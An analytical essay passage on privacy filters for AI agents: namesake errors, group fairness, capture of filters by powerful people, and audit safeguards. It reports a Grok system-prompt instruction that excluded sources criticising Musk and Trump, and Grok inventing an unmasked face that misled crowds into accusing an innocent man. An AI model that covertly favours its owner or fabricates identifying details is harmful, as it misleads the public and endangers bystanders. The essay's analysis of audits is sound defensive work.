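A filter can also treat a private person as public when they share a name with someone famous, because a model may carry over its associations with the famous person, as Staufer and colleagues note.

Chatbots sometimes confuse people who share a name. ChatGPT gave the journalist Matt Novak another Matt Novak's phone number. Pham and colleagues cite an older example from automated screening, in which major credit agencies marked people's files as criminal because their names were similar or identical to those of people under government sanctions.

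A filter can reduce the risk by estimating separately whether the draft refers to the famous person. Suppose an agent writes about a dispute over a hedge and names Paul Harrow, which is also the name of an invented senator. The filter gives the senator a 1% chance of being private and any other Paul Harrow a 95% chance. If the draft has a 60% chance of referring to the senator, then:

chance of being private = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.386

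At a threshold of 0.1, the filter should withhold the passage even though the senator is the more likely match, because it should publish only if it is more than about 90% sure that the draft means him. A filter that didn't account for who else the draft might mean would use the senator's 1% and publish.

This protects private namesakes but makes suppression more likely for public figures with common names. A judge called Maria Garcia shares her name with thousands of private people, so a filter can't reliably identify her unless the draft mentions her court. Naming the court also helps readers avoid blaming another Maria Garcia. However, Staufer and colleagues warn that more context can push a model towards stereotypes, for example when a town or occupation suggests a particular kind of person.

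### Two groups under one threshold

A filter can treat two groups unequally even if its probabilities are calibrated and it uses the same threshold for everyone. Suppose an agent's drafts name 1,000 people from each of two groups, and half of each group is private. Group A gets plenty of news coverage, so the filter gives each member either a 10% or a 90% probability of being private. Group B gets less coverage, and the filter gives 400 of its members a 50% probability. An exposure is three times as bad as a suppression, so the threshold is 25%.

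| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% chance of being private | 500, of whom 50 are private | 300, of whom 30 are private |
| People with a 50% chance | 0 | 400, of whom 200 are private |
| People with a 90% chance | 500, of whom 450 are private | 300, of whom 270 are private |
| Private people exposed | 50 of 500 (10%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Public people suppressed | 50 of 500 (10%) | 230 of 500 (46%) |
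| Total cost at 3:1 | 200 | 320 |

The filter withholds nearly half the passages about B's public figures. B's officials therefore face less scrutiny than A's, and people who rely on the agent learn less about them.

The developer could raise B's threshold to 0.6. This would allow more scrutiny of B's officials by reducing the suppression rate from 46% to 6%, but the exposure rate for B's private people would rise from 6% to 46%, and the total cost from 320 to 720. The developer would also be treating exposure of a private person in B as only two-thirds as bad as suppression of a report about a public figure, while still treating exposure in A as three times as bad. The filter would also need to predict each person's group, perhaps from their name, and would sometimes get it wrong.

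Another option is to equalize both error rates across A and B. The filter doesn't have enough information to match B's rates to A's, but it can match A's to B's by withholding a random 40% of the passages about A's 10% group. Both groups then have 6% exposure and 46% suppression. This doesn't help anyone in B. In A, it protects 20 more private people but suppresses 180 more passages about public figures, and raises the group's cost from 200 to 320.

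If the probabilities for B are themselves wrong, the developer should instead recalibrate them and keep the threshold at 0.25. Suppose that only 20% of the people in B whom the filter rates as 50% likely to be private really are, because it mistakes a lack of English coverage for a lack of power. Recalibration would lower their estimate to 20%, which is below the threshold, so the filter would publish those passages as it does similar ones about A.

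If the 50% estimates are accurate, the filter needs more information about those people, from sources such as official registers or news in their own language. The developer could also send the 400 cases to human reviewers. If each review cost 0.2 and the reviewers were always right, B's exposure and suppression rates would both be 6%, and its total cost would fall to 200, the same as A's. Reviewers who can't read the local language and search only in English would probably repeat many of the filter's mistakes.

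## How can powerful people get themselves treated as private?

A filter with little information about a district governor may suppress reports on him by accident, but the governor could also cause this on purpose. He could threaten to sue the filter's developer, ask his supporters to report every post about him, buy the company, or get a law passed against the posts. Any of these could lead to filter capture, in which the people a filter can shield from scrutiny gain influence over its rules, lists of names or complaint process.

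The documented cases come from chatbots, a search engine and social networks, not from filters on AI agents. In some cases the company admitted what had happened, while in others outsiders can only infer it from the timing.

### Names that ChatGPT would not print

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not print the name David Mayer and instead broke off its reply with an error message. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to 404 Media, typing Mayer's, Zittrain's or Turley's name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat.

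Several of these people have public roles. Deccan Herald identifies Hood as an Australian mayor, Turley as a law professor and Fox News legal analyst, Zittrain as a Harvard professor and Faber as a CNBC news anchor. It was unclear which David Mayer the block was for. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* suggests a Rothschild heir, while Deccan Herald's headline refers to a dead professor.

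Hood's case is the best evidence that a complaint led to a block. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely described Hood, a whistleblower, as having been imprisoned for bribery, and he threatened to sue OpenAI. About a month later, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT failed when given his name. TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false claim. Willison (2024) writes that the two sides settled out of court and that many of the others on the list had also complained of defamation.

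OpenAI said it was working on a fix, and ChatGPT could print "David Mayer" again within a day, according to ZME Science. The other five names stayed blocked, and OpenAI did not explain why. Some users suspected requests under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology ethics at Oxford, told reporters that fear of legal trouble might be a reason. Outside influence may explain the blocks on Faber's and Zittrain's names, but these reports don't establish it.

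Hood had good reason to complain, but the block removed much more than the false claim. It also kept ChatGPT from mentioning the bribery he had exposed, his decisions as mayor or anyone else called Brian Hood. A developer may still find such a block attractive, because it is easy to add and prevents every future false statement about the man who threatened to sue.

Willison notes that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps, not OpenAI's API, which developers use to build their own programs on the company's models. An agent built on the API could therefore have written about Hood. Within the apps, the block may have given other people a way to avoid scrutiny. A blocked name in a prompt ended the chat, so an official who added "Jonathan Turley" to a footnote in the council's minutes might have stopped ChatGPT from summarising them.

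### Requests to remove search results

Google has far more data on complaints, from the removal requests it has received in Europe since the Google Spain ruling. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analyses requests covering 3.2 million web addresses. In a summary of the paper, Bursztein writes that private individuals made 84% of the requests. Over four years, politicians and government officials asked Google to remove 65,933 addresses, and celebrities and other public figures outside government asked it to remove 76,602. Together these equal about 4.5% of the 3.2 million, although that total covers five years.

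Google labels anyone who doesn't fit a special category a "private individual" by default. A powerful but little-known landlord would probably count as private, and so might an official whom the reviewer didn't recognise. The figures therefore don't measure how many requests came from powerful people.

A few requesters make many of the right-to-be-forgotten requests to Google. Bertram and colleagues found that 1,000 requesters made 16% of them, and Help Net Security's *How Google applies Europe's Right to Be Forgotten* reports that the top 10,000 accounted for 34% of the web addresses. Using earlier data, Search Engine Land (2018) attributes 21% of removals to law firms and reputation-management firms. These firms may represent many ordinary clients, so the concentration doesn't prove that powerful people dominate the system. But someone who can pay a firm can file more requests and argue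 them better than someone who fills in the form alone.

About 17% of removals concerned the requester's legal history, which could be a shoplifting conviction from decades ago or a recent fraud that customers would want to know about. Google granted 43% of requests in the 2018 data, so it did not give in to everyone who complained. Independent reviewers would have to re-judge a sample of its decisions to find out whether it gave in too often to powerful people.

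### Mass reporting on Twitter

On 30 November 2021 Twitter banned users from posting "images or videos of private individuals without their consent". According to ABC News, people could ask Twitter to remove pictures of themselves, with exceptions for protests and other public events, journalists' pictures and anything in the public interest. Under these exceptions, a photograph of marchers at a white nationalist rally should have stayed up.

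Salon's *Far-right extremists use Twitter's new policy against anti-extremism researchers* (2021) reports that a white nationalist told his followers on Telegram, a messaging app, that the policy would help them take down antifascist pages. He shared a list of about 50 accounts to report. Human Rights First (2021) found a list of 48 accounts belonging to journalists, activists and researchers, and traced the list to leaders of an American neo-Nazi party.

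Twitter soon said it had received many "coordinated and malicious reports" and that its enforcement teams had made mistakes. Engadget's *Twitter mistakenly suspended users after extremists abused its private image policy* reports that Twitter had wrongly suspended 12 journalists and researchers. The company began restoring the accounts and started an internal review.

Twitter's admission makes this one of the clearest cases of a group manipulating a privacy rule. The group's power came from numbers rather than public office, but a politician with many followers could use the same method. Critics saw the risk at once. Mother Jones (2021) quotes the extremism researcher Gwen Snyder, who predicted that neo-Nazis would search antifascist accounts for old posts to report. Techdirt (2021) argues that policies like this will always lead to overblocking. Twitter's rule had sensible exceptions, but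 its staff still misjudged the cases of 12 people.

Attackers benefit from filing many reports if reviewers judge each one separately. If a reviewer wrongly upholds 1% of malicious reports and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 reports gets a post removed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A developer can remove this advantage by combining all reports about the same passage into one case. The number of reports then has no effect on the result, though it may still be a reason to review the case sooner.

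### The Grok instruction

The owner of a filter can have it changed without sending complaints. In February 2025, users of X found an instruction in the system prompt of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the standing text that a chatbot receives with each conversation. The instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change, according to Fortune (2025). He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He said that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out and that Musk was never involved.

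So an instruction shielded Musk from criticism, but there is no public evidence that he asked for it. The employee may have hoped to please him or thought the sources were unreliable. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok has often contradicted Musk's political views, which suggests he did not control everything it wrote. But if Babuschkin's account is correct, one employee could change what Grok told the public about two very powerful men without approval from anyone else at xAI.

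An output filter would probably not have caught this, because the instruction excluded some of the evidence before Grok wrote its answer. Grok could still name Musk, and the instruction didn't treat him as a private person. Anyone auditing an agent for this kind of influence has to check which sources its developer allows it to use, as well as its answers.

Users caught the change because they could read the prompt. Babuschkin described the prompt as open to everyone, but The Decoder (2025) notes that it contained an instruction for Grok never to display it. He said the instruction was there to keep Grok from including the prompt in answers by accident. After another unauthorised change some months later, xAI promised to publish the prompt on GitHub.

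### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta gave prominent users special treatment through a programme called cross-check. Automated systems on Facebook and Instagram remove posts that seem to break the rules, but Meta added a second review for celebrities, politicians and other listed users. Meta had a reasonable argument for the extra review. Digital Rights Monitor reports that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day with 99% accuracy, which still meant a million mistakes a day. A mistake about a widely read account also affects more people.

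The list was originally secret and grew to include millions of people, according to R Street Institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check*. Documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that posts Meta would otherwise have removed had received billions of views. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* gives the board's main conclusion in its title. The board recommended changes to transparency, the availability of appeals, and how Meta limits harm from posts it has already found to break the rules. In April 2024, Meta renamed part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

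Cross-check is clear evidence of favourable treatment, but these sources don't show whether anyone got onto the list by asking. Cross-check also protected what powerful people posted, whereas an output filter controls what an agent publishes about them. A similar list in a filter could delay scrutiny of the people on it. Suppose a developer sends every draft about 500 "sensitive" people to a human reviewer, who takes two days. Every report on those people would appear two days late, even if the reviewer approved them all. The developer could describe this as extra care, just as Meta described cross-check as a second layer of review.

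### Daniel's Law and Kratovil v. New Brunswick

In July 2020 a man shot and killed Daniel Anderl, the son of the federal judge Esther Salas, at the family's home. The killer had compiled a dossier on the judge that included her address. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that November. It lets judges, prosecutors, police officers, child protection investigators and relatives who live with them demand that a person or business stop disclosing their home address or unpublished home phone number. Anyone who doesn't comply within ten business days of receiving the demand is liable for at least $1,000 per violation, and for criminal penalties if they acted recklessly or on purpose.

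The safety argument is strong. The plaintiffs in a later case include police and correctional officers who say that people stalked them at home or threatened them or their families. The officers allege that in at least two instances the person found the address through a data broker's website. EPIC, in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp., et al. v. We Inform LLC, et al*, cites growing threats and violence against judges and other court officials. The law is also narrow, since it covers an official's address and phone number but not information about how the official does the job.

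Even a narrow law can obstruct a reporter. In March 2023 Charles Kratovil, the editor of a local news site, asked Anthony Caputo, the police director of New Brunswick, whether he still lived in the city. A police official replied that Daniel's Law protected an officer's "place of residence". Kratovil had not asked for a street address, and nobody had yet sent him a notice. He later obtained Caputo's voter record, which gave an address in Cape May, a two-hour drive away. Caputo sent him a formal notice after Kratovil named the street at a council meeting and gave members copies of the record.

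Kratovil sued for the right to publish the exact address. In *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed that the address was true, lawfully obtained and related to a matter of public concern, but it upheld the law as applied to him. Kratovil could still write that Caputo lived in Cape May, which was enough for readers to ask whether Caputo could do his job from there. Caputo said he rented places near work and stayed in them on weekdays, and his street address would not have settled whether that was true.

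The court also declined to add an exception for news. The federal version of the law exempts addresses in a news story or other speech on a matter of public concern, but New Jersey's legislators had decided that disclosure was dangerous whoever made it. So Caputo used the law to keep a relevant fact out of a news story, but he did not manage to suppress its main point. Nobody took legal action against Kratovil.

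In August 2026 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026) that anyone who misses the deadline owes actual damages, even if they were not careless. The law applies to any "person, business, or association", which could well include the developer or operator of an agent. If it does, the sums could be large. Atlas, the plaintiff, holds the claims of more than 19,000 people, and a developer who received notices from all of them and then let each address through once would owe at least $19 million.

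A frightened developer might block those 19,000 names altogether, which would hide the official conduct of thousands of police officers. A fixed rule against all home addresses would serve the public better. It also wouldn't require a list of protected officials, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

Courts have not settled whether such laws are constitutional. FIRE objects in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that New Jersey's law forbids publication even when the same details remain available in public records. A federal court upheld the law as applied to a political fundraising company (Bloomberg Law, *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit*, 2026). A challenge to the whole law was before a federal appeals court in September (Baranauckas, *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*, 2026). In October another appeals court struck down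 West Virginia's version, but that law let officials sue without first sending a notice, so the ruling may not apply to New Jersey (Smalley, *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, 2026).

### The Minneapolis shooting

On 7 January 2026 agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, approached a car in Minneapolis driven by Renee Nicole Good, a 37-year-old American citizen. As she started to drive away, one of them shot and killed her. A bystander filmed the agent, but he was wearing a mask. The public had an obvious interest in knowing which government employee had killed her.

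Within hours, people were sharing pictures of the masked ICE agent's supposed face. X users had uploaded images of him and asked Grok to remove the mask, and Grok had invented the hidden part. Experts warned in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that AI enhancement tends to make up facial details, so the result can look sharp and still be wrong.

Somebody then attached the name Steve Grove to the invented face. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reproduces a post that demanded his prosecution and gave a phone number for readers to call, and reports that nobody knows how the name became linked to the shooting. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found a Steven Grove in Springfield, Missouri, who owned a gun shop and looked like the man in the pictures. He told her that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed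 his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune is also called Steve Grove, and the newspaper had to announce that the agent had no known connection with the paper.

People also misidentified the dead woman. *This isn't a photo of Renee Nicole Good* (Briceño, 2026) traced one widely shared picture, said to be of her, to a university's 2020 Facebook post about somebody else. FOX 21's *FACT FOCUS* (2026) describes other false pictures, including some said to show the agent with a Nazi tattoo.

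A spokeswoman for the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, told Tuquero that the department would not "expose the name of this officer" and that he had acted according to his training. But Vice President JD Vance and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said publicly that a car had dragged the same agent in June. The details Vance gave matched a federal court filing about an officer named Jonathan Ross, and by the next day the Star Tribune and other outlets had named him.

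The government therefore tried to keep the name secret, but the press published it. The department could argue that naming an officer during public anger puts him and his family at risk. The treatment of Grove suggests that the risk was real, but secrecy moved some of it onto people who had nothing to do with the shooting. IBTimes UK's *AI Misidentification Surge After Renee Good Shooting* (2026) argues that the lack of verified images left a gap that AI pictures filled. An earlier announcement might have helped, but the false pictures spread so fast that it could hardly have prevented them all.

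Suppose an agent had drafted a post that day naming Grove as the shooter. A filter that asked only whether the shooter was a public figure would have let it through, because a government agent who kills someone is public for that act. As with namesakes, the filter also has to estimate whether the draft names the right man. Suppose it gives the real shooter a 2% chance of being private and any other man a 98% chance. If there is a 10% chance that Grove is the shooter, then:

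chance of being private = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.884

This is above the illustrative threshold of 0.80 for the use of public power, so the filter withholds the name. If the court filing makes it 95% certain that Ross is the shooter, the result falls to 0.068 and the filter publishes his name.

But the 0.80 threshold is much too loose for an accusation like this one. The filter would publish a name once it estimated about a 19% chance that it had the right man. The threshold came from an exposure cost of 20 and a suppression cost of 80, which might suit a report about roads contracts, but falsely telling an angry crowd that a man has killed someone is far worse. Raising the exposure cost to 400 lowers the threshold to about 0.17, and the filter would then need an estimate of about 85% to publish the name. In the meantime, it could publish the rest of the report, including the fact that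 an ICE agent shot Good.

### Safeguards against capture

A developer can start by publishing the criteria for deciding who is public and in which matters. The residents' group whose agent can't name the roads official could then show that the filter had violated those criteria. Outsiders also need evidence of how the developer applies the criteria, since Twitter had announced its exceptions and still suspended the wrong people.

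The developer should therefore log every exception. For each name added to a list or change to an instruction, the log would record who asked for it, who approved it, the reason, and when it expires unless renewed. If every change needed a second approver, a lone employee could not have altered Grok's instructions. An owner could still order both employees to approve a change, so an outside auditor should be able to read the log and publish its findings without the owner's permission.

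Publishing the list of names ChatGPT blocked would have prevented much of the suspicion about it, but a woman hiding from a violent former partner can't safely put her name on a public list. The developer could publish the entries for officials and large companies and keep those for private people confidential. Someone still has to sort people into the two groups, and a powerful person may apply as a private one. The auditor should therefore check a sample of the confidential entries. A published count of "private individuals" isn't enough, as Google's default label shows.

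Appeals should be open to authors as well as subjects. Authors can use them only if the filter reports to the agent's operator what it removed and which rule it applied. The filter should also mark the gap in the text, so that readers know something is missing. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal. Auditors should count how many appeals succeed, because Grove had a right of appeal at Meta and it didn't help him.

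A swap test can reveal favouritism that nobody has written down. The auditor gives the filter the same draft twice and changes only the name. The two names should belong to people in the same position, such as the company's owner and the owner of a rival, or a mayor who has threatened to sue and one who hasn't. Swapping a senator for a shopkeeper proves little, because the filter is supposed to treat them differently. The auditor can also test for bias towards fame by giving a well-known name and an obscure one the same office.

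The test needs enough drafts to distinguish bias from chance. Suppose the filter withholds 20% of drafts about its owner and 10% of the same drafts about a rival. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time with 200 drafts for each name, but more than a third of the time with 20 each. The auditor also has to choose claims that could be true of either person, since a filter may block a swapped sentence because it recognises the claim as false. A swap test on finished drafts would also miss an instruction like Grok's, which worked by excluding sources. To detect that kind of instruction, the auditor has to give the whole agent the same research task about each person and compare what it writes.

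### A fast route for private people

These safeguards take time that a private person may not have. If an agent publishes a woman's address on Friday night, she can't wait for a committee to decide whether she is a limited-purpose public figure. Google's average decision took 85 days in 2014 and 6 days in 2019, and even Daniel's Law allows ten business days. Requiring that both sides be heard before anything is removed would leave her in danger to guard against an abuse she isn't committing.

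The developer can give her a fast way to get information removed without giving powerful people the same control over reports on their conduct, because urgency depends mostly on the kind of information. An agent's operator could remove a home address or private phone number within minutes of a request from anyone, including a senator, without first deciding whether the person is public. The public loses little if a powerful person abuses this process. The operator would remove Caputo's street but leave up the report that he lived two hours from his job.

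Accusations are more difficult, because a false one can be as urgent to remove as an address. Grove needed his name removed from the posts about the shooting at once, but the real shooter could have sent the same request and denied everything. The operator could replace the name with "an ICE agent" for up to 24 hours while a human checks the evidence. The reviewer would have found only an invented face and a rumour linking Grove to the shooting, whereas for Ross there was a court filing that matched the vice president's description. By the deadline, the operator should restore the name if good evidence supports the identification, and otherwise leave it out. Once the name is restored, repeated complaints without new evidence should not remove it again.

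Even a 24-hour delay can be too long on the day before an election, and a politician's lawyers will know this. For a report on official conduct, the operator could leave the name in during the review unless the complaint offers specific evidence of a mistake, such as proof that the person was elsewhere. A private person with an honest case may struggle to produce such evidence quickly, so the developer should let them submit it without a lawyer and have a human read it, even at night and on weekends.
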